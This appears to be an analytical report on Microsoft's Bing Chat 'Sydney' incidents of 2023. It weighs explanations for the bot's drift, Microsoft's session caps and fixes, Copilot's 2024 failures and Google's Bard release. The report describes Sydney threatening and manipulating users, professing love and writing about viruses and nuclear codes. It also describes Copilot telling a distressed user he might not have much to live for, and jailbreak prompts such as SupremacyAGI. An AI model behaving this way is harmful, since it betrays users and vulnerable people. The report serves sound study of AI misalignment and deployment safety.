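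Roose then asked what acts might satisfy the shadow self, while telling the bot that he was not suggesting it break any rules. It listed acts such as hacking and spreading misinformation. When he asked for its ultimate fantasy, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and obtaining nuclear access codes. Microsoft's tests had prepared its filter to detect such harmful content, and the filter replaced the message with a generic error, but Roose had time to read the message first.

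The bot then became mistrustful and objected to Roose's questions. A second report on the conversation, by Fortune (2023), describes the bot going from cordial to mistrustful to openly professing love. After Roose reassured it, the bot offered to tell him a secret, which was that its name was Sydney and it was in love with him. Roose had brought up the name himself about an hour earlier, but the bot had not said before that it loved him.

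For much of the second hour, Roose could not get the bot to stop declaring its love for him. He said he was happily married, and it replied that he did not love his spouse. He mentioned a pleasant Valentine's Day dinner with her, and it called the dinner boring. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice with links, then declared its love again. Mollman (2023) quotes Roose as saying the conversation left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

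It is fair to say that Roose provoked the fantasies. The declarations of love are harder to attribute to him, because he repeatedly rejected them and gave the bot an ordinary search task instead.

### Microsoft's account of its first week

Microsoft published its first explanation, *The new Bing & Edge*, on 15 February, before Roose's column appeared. It reports that the company was testing with people in more than 169 countries and that 71% of them had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. The wording does not make clear whether 71% is a share of users or of ratings, or how many people rated the answers. Either way, the figure mostly reflects ordinary searches, and a failure in one session out of thousands would hardly change it, however badly the bot treated that user.

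Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the bot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". It said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. It added that the tone problem took "a lot of prompting", so most users would not see it.

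Roose's conversation was easily long enough to fit this account, but the argument about the year fits less well. The user in that argument seems to have sent about a dozen messages, and the bot accused them of wasting its time after about eight. The exact count is uncertain because Willison published only highlights.

Another conversation that Willison reproduced went wrong even faster. A user asked whether the bot could remember their previous session, and it claimed that it could. When the user asked to see the conversation, the bot produced an empty box. The user pointed this out, and in its third reply the bot said that it had lost its memories and did not know what to do. When the user asked how this made it feel, it said it felt sad and scared, and in its next reply it asked why it had to be Bing Search. The exchange took five messages, within the limit Microsoft later set for sessions.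 Bing Chat threatened Marvin von Hagen even sooner, in reply to a single message.

These cases show that conversations did not have to be long to fail, but long ones may still have failed much more often. People published the conversations that went wrong, so the transcripts cannot be used to estimate how often conversations of any length failed.

The first cause Microsoft gave, confusion about the question, does not describe the published conversations well. The bot understood what Curious_Evolver was claiming and answered each point, and it handled Roose's request about the rake correctly. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, gave a more useful version on Twitter. He wrote that in long exchanges the model became confused about who had said what, so it continued the pattern of the text, and the most likely continuation of an argument is more argument. This could explain why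 a quarrel kept getting worse even though one side stayed polite. It could also explain why Roose's change of subject worked for only one reply, because the session already contained a lot of text about love.

The second cause, mirroring, explains the bot's "shadow self" replies to Roose, who had asked for dark language. It may also explain Deepa Gupta's quarrel in November, in which both sides were rude. It does not explain the argument about the year, in which the bot turned hostile first, or the declarations of love. In those conversations, the bot could have been copying only the tone of its own earlier replies.

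In the same post, Microsoft wrote that people were using the chat for "social entertainment" and that it had not fully envisioned this use. People had been chatting with ChatGPT for fun since its release ten weeks before Bing Chat launched, so the use was foreseeable and belonged in the Impact Assessment. Microsoft's statement suggests that the team gave it too little attention.

### Rival explanations

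Microsoft has not published how it trained the model, so outsiders had to work from the transcripts, the leaked instructions and remarks by executives. Much of their discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

Bing Chat's threats were puzzling because ChatGPT, which came from the same developer and had far more users, had not threatened people in this way. Willison had already suggested that Microsoft skipped the training from human ratings that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, developed this idea in a long comment on LessWrong. He proposed that Bing Chat was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) using sample dialogues, with little or no training from human ratings.

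The difference between the two methods matters most after a mistake. A model trained only to imitate good dialogues has seen few examples of what should follow a strange reply of its own, so one strange reply makes the next more likely. A model trained from ratings writes its own replies during training, and raters mark down the bad ones, so it can learn to return to normal after a mistake.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce trouble in long sessions. Suppose a normal conversation has a 1% chance of going off course at each turn and never recovers. The share of conversations off course after *T* turns is then

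1 − 0.99ᵀ

which is about 5% after 5 turns, 14% after 15 and 40% after 50. Now suppose that a conversation that has gone off course has a 50% chance of recovering at each turn. The share settles at about 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.5), or 2%, however long the session lasts. On this account, long sessions are dangerous because the model cannot recover, and a few sessions will still go wrong at the start.

Branwen also pointed to the bot's habit of repeating a sentence with small changes, which is common in models that have had little training beyond predicting text. He was right that the model was a GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed a month later. OpenAI's reported warning that the model needed more training also fits his account, though the report does not specify what kind. Sarah Bird said at the launch that Microsoft and OpenAI were improving the model "through fine-tuning", but researchers use that term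 for training with or without human feedback. In March, Parakhin referred to models trained with human feedback when he described Bing's new chat modes, but Microsoft could have just added that training or used it all along.

Other people on the forum thought Microsoft might have used human ratings to give its bot a livelier character than ChatGPT's, and chosen that character badly. In the metaprompt, Microsoft did instruct the bot to give entertaining and engaging replies. Without the training records, it is hard to tell whether the model was never taught to stay calm or was taught to be lively.

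A second explanation is based on the model's training text, which includes many stories about artificial minds that resent their makers, fear deletion or fall in love with humans. When a conversation starts to resemble one of these stories, the next line of the story becomes a likely reply. Willison wrote that the bot in the memory conversation had "absorbed far too much schlocky science fiction" and was not having an existential crisis. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) read Roose's transcript as improvised theatre, in which a performer accepts whatever a partner suggests and builds on it.

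The idea that Bing Chat was imitating fiction about rebellious computers fits the shadow self exchange well, because Roose set the scene and the bot responded in character. It fits the argument about the year less well, because that exchange is more like a quarrel on an internet forum, though the model had learned from plenty of those too. The idea explains where the character came from, but not why Bing Chat took it on so readily when ChatGPT, which had learned from much the same fiction, did not.

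Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the case as misalignment, meaning that a system behaves in ways its developers did not want. He collected screenshots in a post that February, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, and wrote that he was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be. He also raised a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat might be running on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that failures in which a model acts as though it has goals of its own might be harder to remove from larger models. He cited research he had done with colleagues at Anthropic as partial evidence.

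Some readers objected to the word "misaligned" because a model can write that it wants to hurt someone without any process inside it that plans to do so, just as an actor can play a murderer. Hubinger replied that he had chosen the examples by a simpler test, whether the bot was doing what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted, and that threats to customers plainly failed it. Others were less sure that the difference between acting and intending would matter once software carried out whatever such a model wrote, since it would also carry out a plan written in character.

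The disagreement was partly about definitions, but later events could test the hypothesis about size. OpenAI released the finished GPT-4 on 14 March, and it did not produce a similar wave of threats. Size alone was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour, and whatever OpenAI did to the model between the early and final versions seems to have mattered more. Another reader noticed that the Anthropic research had also found large models inclined to agree with their users, whereas Bing Chat had refused to concede even what year it was.

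### Later research on drift and personas

Researchers have since studied why chatbots depart from their usual character. Their results help in judging between these explanations, but the evidence about Bing Chat is indirect because they studied other models.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked at models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They instructed three openly available models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The main difference between the characters turned out to be how closely they resembled the models' default manner as a helpful assistant. The researchers then defined a direction:

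assistant axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the characters

Projecting a reply's activations onto this direction gives a single number, which falls as the model moves away from its default manner.

In conversations about coding and other well-defined tasks, the number stayed in its normal range. It fell when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the number within its normal range, harmful and bizarre replies became less common, which is good evidence that the drift helped cause them. When they pushed the number far below that range, the model often began to write in a mystical and theatrical style.

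Roose's questions about rules, wishes and a shadow self resemble the kind that caused drift, and so does asking a bot how it feels to lose its memory. The argument about the year fits less well, because the user was discussing a cinema listing. The results also suggest that Microsoft's emphasis on length was partly misplaced, since a shorter session about the bot's inner life may drift when a long one about code does not.

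Drift can also begin well before 15 questions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who had Llama 2, another of Meta's models, talk to itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. It also cites Baltaji and colleagues (2024), who found that instructing several models to debate one another made their characters less stable. That result is closer to the argument about the year, though the models were arguing with each other and not with a person.

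This work supports the role-play account most. Lu and colleagues also examined one of their models as it was before it was trained as an assistant, and found nearly the same range of characters. It therefore seems that a model learns many characters from human writing and that later training selects one without erasing the rest. The researchers concluded that this training ties a model only loosely to the assistant character. In a 2025 essay that *Attractor States* also discusses, the blogger nostalgebraist makes the related argument that developers never fully define the assistant, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training.

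The fine-tuning explanation has also gained support because it fits with the other one. If training selects a model's character, less training or different training could make the model keep to that character less reliably. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong advice. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model began to mention other characters, including a "bad boy" persona, much more often than a model rewarded for correct advice. A change in training can therefore alter which character a model adopts. Nobody has suggested that Microsoft rewarded bad advice, so the experiment supports the general mechanism and not any particular mistake by the Bing team.

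Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, attribute the original Sydney to a combination of a long and strange metaprompt, probably imperfect training in following instructions, and a badly chosen sampling method. Sampling is the way a system picks each word from the likely candidates, and a poor method can make a model repeat itself. They offer this explanation as background and did not test it. Their experiment gave 12 models either the leaked metaprompt or the bare instruction "You are Sydney", and asked each for children's stories about animals.

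Newer models can imitate Sydney from the instruction alone, because they learned from the articles and transcripts of 2023. Some even reproduce its repetitive phrasing, although they have no sampling problem. Getting a chatbot to behave like Sydney now therefore shows what the internet wrote about Sydney, and very little about why the original behaved as it did. Researchers can no longer test the original, either. Milička and Bednářová note that the leaked metaprompt does not bring it back even on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models they could still use, since Bing ran on a version that is no longer available. This at least suggests that the metaprompt alone was not responsible.

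Hubinger's description has held up better than his hypothesis. Researchers now routinely call this kind of behaviour misalignment, but they have since looked mainly at training and the type of conversation, and have found drift in models much smaller than the largest ones.

### Whether Microsoft could have found it in the laboratory

Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, before his column appeared. Scott said he did not know why the bot had declared its love. He suggested that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed, and that the further a user teased a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it got from reality. He called the conversation part of the learning process and was glad it was happening in the open. Such things, he said, "would be impossible to discover in the lab". In its post on the first week, Microsoft claimed more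 mildly that the work "can't be done solely in the lab".

Pre-release testing could not have found every failure. Thousands of users will try things that no test team has thought of, and some of the failures depended on press coverage that did not exist before the launch. A tester would not have predicted that Bing Chat would try to break up the columnist Kevin Roose's marriage, and repeating his questions might have produced a different ending each time.

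Scott's stronger claim holds only if the failures were so rare that a large public was needed to find them, and the transcripts are evidence against that. The memory conversation took five messages and began with an obvious question to ask a chatbot. The argument about the year needed a wrong answer and a user who would not accept it, and Microsoft knew that the bot gave wrong answers. Roose's conversation was longer, but his questions were short and simple. By the earlier calculation, testers who target the right kind of conversation may need only a few hundred attempts to find such failures.

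Parakhin wrote on Twitter that the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and responsible AI issues. He also wrote that most sessions lasted one to three turns. A team that sampled its trial data at random would therefore have read mostly short searches. Microsoft also set the bot up to try to break itself, he wrote, but it was less creative than real users and "very nice by default". If the simulated user's politeness kept it from sustaining a quarrel, running it thousands more times would have added little.

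Lu and colleagues later produced drift in a laboratory, using simulated users who were distressed or curious about the model's nature. They had three more years of research to draw on and knew about cases like Roose's. But their conversations did not require large numbers of real users, and Microsoft's simulator could have run similar ones before the launch if someone had created a simulated user who argued back or asked the bot about itself.

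## The limits and other repairs

On 17 February 2023, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped Bing Chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Fortune (2023), citing The New York Times, reported that just before the cap Microsoft had been considering shorter conversations, a way to restart them and a setting for the bot's tone. All three changes reached users within about two weeks. The cap came first, probably because Microsoft could add it without retraining the model.

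### How the cap worked

The cap limited how much of its own earlier text the model could build on. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the earlier turns, including the model's replies. Microsoft told users that it had to clear this context "so the model won't get confused", and pointed them to a broom icon, beside the search box, that started a fresh session.

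Clearing the session limits how long a bad conversation lasts, but it does little about how often one starts. Take the invented numbers used earlier, a 1% chance at each turn of going off course and no chance of recovering, and suppose that a user sends 50 messages in a day. In a single session, the average share of replies written while the bot is off course would be

1 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁵⁰) ÷ 50 ≈ 22%

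In ten sessions of five turns, the same sum over five terms gives about 3%. But the chance that something goes wrong at least once during the day is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, in both cases. With a cap, the user would still see an occasional odd reply, but would not spend two hours with a bot that kept producing them.

Microsoft had reported trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions, so it capped sessions at five. It did not explain why it chose five rather than ten, but there was reason for a wide margin, since several of the published conversations had gone wrong well before 15 questions, some within five.

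Microsoft argued that the cap would have little effect on most people. In the same post, it wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, or 25 turns if Microsoft counted messages from both sides. A spokesperson told Comeau (2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*) that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more.

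It is unclear from these figures how many sessions reached 15 questions. If Microsoft counted the bot's replies as messages, 15 questions meant about 30 messages, and the share was below 10%. If it counted only what users typed, the share was 10%, and the conditions for drift were fairly common. Even the 1% of sessions that ran to 50 messages or more amounted to many conversations. More than a million people had tried the preview by 22 February, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft is bringing its Bing chatbot to a phone near you* (2023), so just one conversation each would have produced about 10,000 of that length.

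### The later increases

Microsoft started raising the limits after four days. Neowin's *Microsoft expands new Bing chat limits, with major improvements coming Thursday* quotes Microsoft's promise to "bring back longer chats" responsibly. Executives announced most of the later increases on Twitter, and sites such as Neowin and OnMSFT (2023) reported them. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reproduces the release notes for the increase to 15 turns, and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) reported that increase in June.

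| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Announced by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Bing blog | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Bing blog | Neowin |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Mikhail Parakhin | Neowin |
| About 4 March | 8 | 100 | Parakhin | Neowin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | Parakhin | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Yusuf Mehdi | Neowin |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | Release notes | Windows Central |
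| 26 March, as a test | 20 | 200 | Michael Schechter | Neowin |
| 28 March | 20 | 200 | Jordi Ribas | OnMSFT |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Ribas | Okemwa |

Less than six weeks after imposing the cap, Microsoft allowed sessions longer than the ones it had blamed for the trouble, and by June it allowed sessions twice as long as those. With the invented numbers above, a cap of 30 would let the share of off-course replies climb back from 3% to about 14%, so the increases made sense only if Microsoft had reduced the drift by other means or was willing to accept more of it.

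The executives said it was the former, without giving numbers. When Mehdi announced the ten-turn limit, he cited "steady progress with quality of experience". Parakhin wrote on 7 March that the limit of eight "seems to be holding up fine", and Schechter, a Bing vice president, said that Microsoft was trying 20 turns over a weekend "to see how things go". Someone at Microsoft was evidently watching the conversations and using them to set the limit, but the company has not published what it measured or what result would have made it stop raising the limit.

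Raising the limit in small steps was still sensible. But the Responsible AI Standard called for safe operating ranges before release, and Microsoft was using the public as testers to find the safe range for session length after launch.

### What else Microsoft changed

The cap did not address the causes of strange replies, but Microsoft made other changes that did. Outsiders also noticed some changes that the company never confirmed.

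| Change | Problem it addressed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reset button | Old turns influencing a new topic | Microsoft announced it |
| Turn counter | Users not knowing when a session would end | Microsoft announced it |
| Tone selector | Replies in a style the user did not want | Microsoft announced it |
| Tags on the model's input | The model losing track of who had said what | Parakhin announced it |
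| New metaprompt versions | The bot's tone, and rules that had become too tight | Parakhin announced them |
| Classifiers for chat | Harmful content in messages and replies | Microsoft described them, without saying which it added after the launch |
| Ending talk about feelings, Sydney or the bot's rules | Conversations about the bot itself | Users and reporters noticed it |

Parakhin gave the most specific diagnosis in a Twitter exchange quoted in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023). He said that when a user kept writing very rude or strange messages, the model mixed up who had said what and predicted the user's next message instead of answering. If the user was being rude, the predicted message would be rude too. Parakhin called this a "vector of attack we missed initially".

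Microsoft responded to this with the tagging system. On 24 February Parakhin said that it was fully in place and let the model "disambiguate between different parts of the context". gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) explains that the tags help the model tell instructions, user messages and search results apart. The site was too optimistic in expecting this to end the confusion. Tags make it easier for the model to recognise its own earlier words, but it can still carry on in the same tone. The tags also address only some of the cases. They might have helped in a long exchange of insults, but in the argument about the year the bot was not confusing its own messages with the user's.

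Microsoft also kept rewriting the metaprompt. Parakhin announced "Prompt v96" that week and added, "we iterated on prompts a lot". If the numbering was continuous, the rules that Kevin Liu and von Hagen had extracted were one of nearly a hundred versions. Version 96 changed the bot's tone of voice and relaxed some constraints. Parakhin said that Microsoft needed the tagging system in place first, then the new prompt, before it could allow longer sessions. Microsoft had therefore tied increases in the cap to particular repairs, and was not simply lifting it as the publicity faded.

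The bot's refusal to talk about itself is harder to trace. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that users noticed it on 17 February, the same day as the cap. Five days later, a reporter found that the bot stopped responding after messages that mentioned feelings or Sydney, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About ‘Feelings’* (2023). When she asked whether she could call it Sydney as a pretend name, it answered that it had nothing to tell her about Sydney and added, "This conversation is over. Goodbye." The Associated Press found that the bot also declined technical questions about how it worked, though it had answered such questions a week earlier.

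In its reply to Bloomberg, which Slashdot's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About 'Feelings'* (2023) reproduces, Microsoft said only that it would "continue to tune our techniques and limits". The consistent results make a deliberate restriction very likely, but they do not show whether Microsoft used a new line in the metaprompt, a classifier that detected certain subjects, or both. Willison thought Microsoft had used filters.

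Ending conversations at the first mention of feelings was a crude measure, but unlike the cap, it removed many of the openings for conversations about the bot itself to go wrong within a few turns. The bot also cut off people who had asked nothing unreasonable, in a tone that suited a search engine little better than the old one.

The tone selector arrived in early March. In its release notes, Microsoft describes a "Precise" setting with shorter answers closer to search, a "Creative" one with longer and more descriptive answers, and "Balanced" in between. Microsoft had said after the first week that it was looking for ways to give people finer control of the bot's tone. The selector let them choose the style of an answer, but it could not stop the bot from responding as if offended. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* notes that Jordi Ribas, the head of search, was still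 asking users whether there should be two settings or three, so Microsoft was also treating the selector as an ordinary question of product design.

In the same notes, Microsoft announced the turn counter, with coloured lights under each reply, and said it had improved behaviours that "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial". It was correcting both hostility and the excessive caution that its own repairs had introduced.

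### What the repairs cost

The cap "was met with backlash on social media", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Until 24 February, Microsoft also counted ordinary Bing searches toward the daily limit, so people could use up their chat allowance without meaning to chat.

Others complained that the bot had become less capable. Windows Latest (2023) called it "very dumbed down" after its own tests, and reported that it would no longer create questionnaires. The site attributed this to changes on Microsoft's servers, but Microsoft did not confirm that it had removed the feature. A model's output varies between attempts, so a few failed requests are weak evidence of a deliberate change. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good* argued more broadly that the company was making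 its product worse in its rush to repair it.

One side effect of the repairs was that the bot sometimes refused to continue a conversation for no obvious reason. In late April, more than two months after the cap, Parakhin was still working on these cases and announced that his team had reduced "the most egregious category by more than 3x". Search Engine Roundtable (2023) asked him which category he meant and got no answer. A threefold reduction could be from 30% of conversations to 10%, or from 0.3% to 0.1%. It is still one of the few measured improvements in the bot's behaviour that Microsoft announced, though it concerned this side effect rather than the hostility that had prompted the repairs.

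### Whether the repairs worked

Microsoft acted quickly once the press began covering the conversations. It published an explanation two days later and capped the length of chat sessions two days after that. Under the Standard, it should already have had a plan for rolling back the system or switching off individual features. It could have paused the preview, or turned off the chat window and kept the AI answers on the results page, but it kept everything running with shorter sessions.

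Microsoft also kept expanding access to the bot, adding it to the Bing and Edge phone apps and to Skype on 22 February, five days after the cap. Users still had to get through the waiting list. The tagging system, which Parakhin expected to bring "significant" improvements, was not fully in place until two days later. A more cautious company would have finished the tagging system first. The cap already applied, however, and people were no more likely to provoke the bot on a phone than at a desk.

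By March the published conversations had become fewer and milder. OnMSFT's *Bing Chat one month in* (2023) observed on 7 March that the limits and other changes seemed to have helped, because the negative press had lessened while the bot kept some personality. That is a fair impression, but less negative press is poor evidence that the bot failed less often. Reporters lose interest in a story they have already written, and they have less to quote when the bot ends every conversation about its feelings.

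Microsoft dropped the waiting list on 4 May and reported that customers had held more than half a billion chats in 90 days. If one chat in 100,000 had gone badly wrong, a rate invented for illustration, there would have been about 5,000 bad chats, most of which nobody would have published. In the announcement, Microsoft said it was acting on what it had learned during the preview. It listed misinformation, data safety and harmful or discriminatory content among the problems it was working on, but did not mention the bot's tone.

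There is no public figure for how often Bing Chat gave hostile or lovesick replies, in its first ten days or since. Microsoft could have calculated one, because it held the transcripts and already had a pipeline for scoring conversations. Outsiders also can't tell which repair helped most, because Microsoft introduced the cap, the refusals, the tags and a new metaprompt within about eight days. Only Microsoft could separate their effects, since it could compare sessions at limits of 6, 10 and 20.

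Mehdi did not regret releasing the bot. According to GBH, he told reporters in March that a company can find only so much in a laboratory and has to test with customers. The quick repairs are the best argument for his view, because Parakhin's team diagnosed a fault from real conversations and changed the product within days. But they are also evidence against it, because none of them depended on a discovery that only a million users could have made. In January, the team could already have added a session limit, a reset button and labels showing who had said what.

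By September, according to OnMSFT, Microsoft's Parakhin was writing that "nobody hits 30" and that the limit was now mostly a way to slow down automated programs and remind people to start afresh when they changed the subject. Yet in its paper for the British AI Safety Summit that autumn, Microsoft listed the limit on exchanges among its steps to manage Bing Chat's risks and said it was meant to limit conversational drift. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a limit that almost nobody reaches does little to keep ordinary conversations from drifting.

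### Copilot in early 2024

Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in November 2023. In late February 2024, a year after the Sydney conversations, users again published disturbing replies, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating. One user had told Copilot that they had post-traumatic stress disorder and asked it not to use emojis. Copilot used them anyway and wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should end his life. Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he did not have a lot to live for.

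Microsoft responded that the replies came from a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and that people using the service as intended would not encounter replies like these. It said it had strengthened its filters to detect and block such prompts. Fraser denied using any trick.

The company's description fits some of that month's conversations well, such as those in which users gave Copilot a text they had passed around, which said its new name was SupremacyAGI and people had to worship it, and the bot played along. But the description is a poor fit for Fraser's conversation because, even if he was testing the bot, he asked something that a person in real distress might ask. That was a foreseeable use, so it belonged in the Impact Assessment.

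The emoji exchange resembles the mechanism that Gwern Branwen had proposed for Sydney. The model used an emoji by mistake, the mistake became part of the text it was continuing, and the most natural continuation was text from someone who had used the emoji on purpose. A cap on turns does not prevent this, because the failure did not require a long session.

Microsoft had changed the model and its instructions since February 2023, so these replies may have had a different cause from the earlier ones. But they show that after a year of repairs, the chatbot still did not reliably stay calm with a vulnerable user. Microsoft responded much as it had to the first Sydney conversations, by emphasising that the prompting was unusual and adjusting the system after publication.

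### Changes to the review

Between the two episodes, Microsoft changed how it tested products before release. Its summit paper set out a plan for the independent AI Red Team to test every high-risk generative product. This addressed a weakness, because the people who tested Bing Chat may have reported to the people who wanted to launch it. But Microsoft was still "implementing" the processes, and they applied only to products classed as high risk. A search engine with a chat window might not have seemed high risk in January 2023.

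Microsoft had also rewritten its guidance on threat modelling to cover risks specific to AI. It required this exercise, in which a team works out how its product could be harmed or cause harm, for all its products. It was also preparing to have outside experts test new, highly capable models before release, as it had promised in July 2023 alongside commitments that several companies made at the White House. The promise covered models that Microsoft might train itself, and the tests would look for dangerous capabilities in areas including biology and cybersecurity. It would not have applied to GPT-4, which OpenAI trained, and a test for those capabilities would not have revealed that a chatbot could respond as if offended.

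The change most relevant to the Sydney problem was in red teaming, which Microsoft said now covered harmful or "otherwise problematic" content that Bing Chat might produce for users who meant no harm. That description could include the bot's declaration of love to a married columnist, which fitted none of the categories Microsoft had named for its earlier measurements. The newer measurements it described did not clearly address such behavior. Its examples were whether an answer matched its sources, whether it was relevant and how closely it resembled a model answer. A bot could score well on all three while insulting the user, though Microsoft said it was expanding the range of measurements.

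The paper did not change who could stop a release. The Deployment Safety Board still reviewed the most capable models, and Microsoft said only that it expected the process to evolve. The AI Red Team could report that a product was unsafe but could not veto its release.

Microsoft continued central red teaming. In January 2025 members of the AI Red Team wrote that they had tested more than 100 generative products. One of their case studies examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, the kind of conversation Microsoft had failed to prepare for in 2023 and again in 2024. Readers cannot tell from that total how many high-risk products Microsoft released without red-team testing, or whether the team's findings ever delayed a launch.

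## Whether competition weakened the review

Google faced much the same pressure as Microsoft in early 2023 and opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public six weeks after Bing Chat. Reporters learned more about the advice Google's reviewers gave than about the advice Microsoft's reviewers gave. Bard is therefore the best available comparison for judging how much the race between the two companies explains what went wrong with Bing Chat.

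### Google's release of Bard

Google had refused to release a chatbot before. In 2020, its researchers built a language model called Meena and encouraged the company to add it to its voice assistant. Executives objected that Meena did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, an article that summarises newspaper reports. It adds that the executives were sensitive to criticism after Google fired two prominent AI ethics researchers, so they may have been protecting the company's reputation as much as its users.

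ChatGPT changed Google's attitude to risk. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. Bloomberg drew on internal documents and on 18 current and former employees, who said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults as long as the company called it an experiment.

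That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group responsible for upholding its AI principles that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored its products on their readiness in several categories. Products still needed 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80% or 85%, rather than 99%, might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. This is the most direct evidence from either company that competition lowered a standard for release. But it comes from a remark in a meeting, and because the remark concerned bias, it is weak evidence of how carefully Google checked whether a chatbot would turn hostile.

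On 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). He wrote that trusted testers would use it first and the public within weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, Google's model for conversation. This version needed less computing power, so it could serve more people.

A Twitter advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included an answer suggesting that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A ground-based telescope had taken them in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error shortly before Google presented its AI plans on 8 February. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% that day, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*.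 The presentation also disappointed investors because Google did not explain how or when it would add Bard to its search engine, so the error cannot account for the whole fall.

A Google spokesperson told reporters that the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week". Google had advertised Bard's answers before its outside testers had properly started. gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement* reports that employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" in messages seen by CNBC.

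Google employees who tried Bard also criticized it. One wrote to an internal group in February, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong. Another tester said its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its advice on scuba diving could kill someone.

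In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. The New York Times reported that two reviewers had tried to stop the release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision was not solely hers. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

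The two accounts differ about who made the decision. Gennai did not deny in her published reply that her reviewers considered Bard unready, and in her version the people who decided included leaders with commercial responsibilities. Microsoft's most significant AI cases also went to senior executives. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most Google products were almost entirely voluntary, while Microsoft's reviews appear to have been more compulsory, at least on paper.

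Google opened Bard on 21 March to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, described it as an experiment and said that Google had capped the number of exchanges in each conversation to keep it helpful and on topic. Google also limited how much of a conversation Bard could take into account, an ability that its FAQ, quoted by Search Engine Land, called "purposefully limited for now". Microsoft had capped Bing Chat's conversations only after the trouble began. Google has not said whether it took the idea from Microsoft, but by then Sydney had been in the news for a month.

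For *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, Liedtke (2023) talked with Bard for several hours. Bard invented parts of his career, and one of its drafts wrongly said that a jury had convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, on every charge. Bard showed none of Bing Chat's disturbing tendencies. One draft declared undying love, but Liedtke had asked for a Shakespearean sonnet. A few hours with one reporter could easily miss a rare failure, so the test is only modest evidence that Bard behaved better than Bing Chat.

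| | Microsoft's Bing Chat | Google's Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Reported objections | OpenAI wanted more training; some employees feared false answers | Employees found its answers wrong or dangerous; reviewers judged it unready |
| Who overrode them | Not public | Gennai, according to unnamed people; a group of senior leaders, according to Gennai |
| Time from announcement to opening | None | 43 days, with trusted testers |
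| Limits at release | Waiting list and query limits | Sign-up in two countries, a cap on exchanges, limited use of earlier messages |
| Failures seen | Factual errors, insults, threats, declarations of love | Factual errors |

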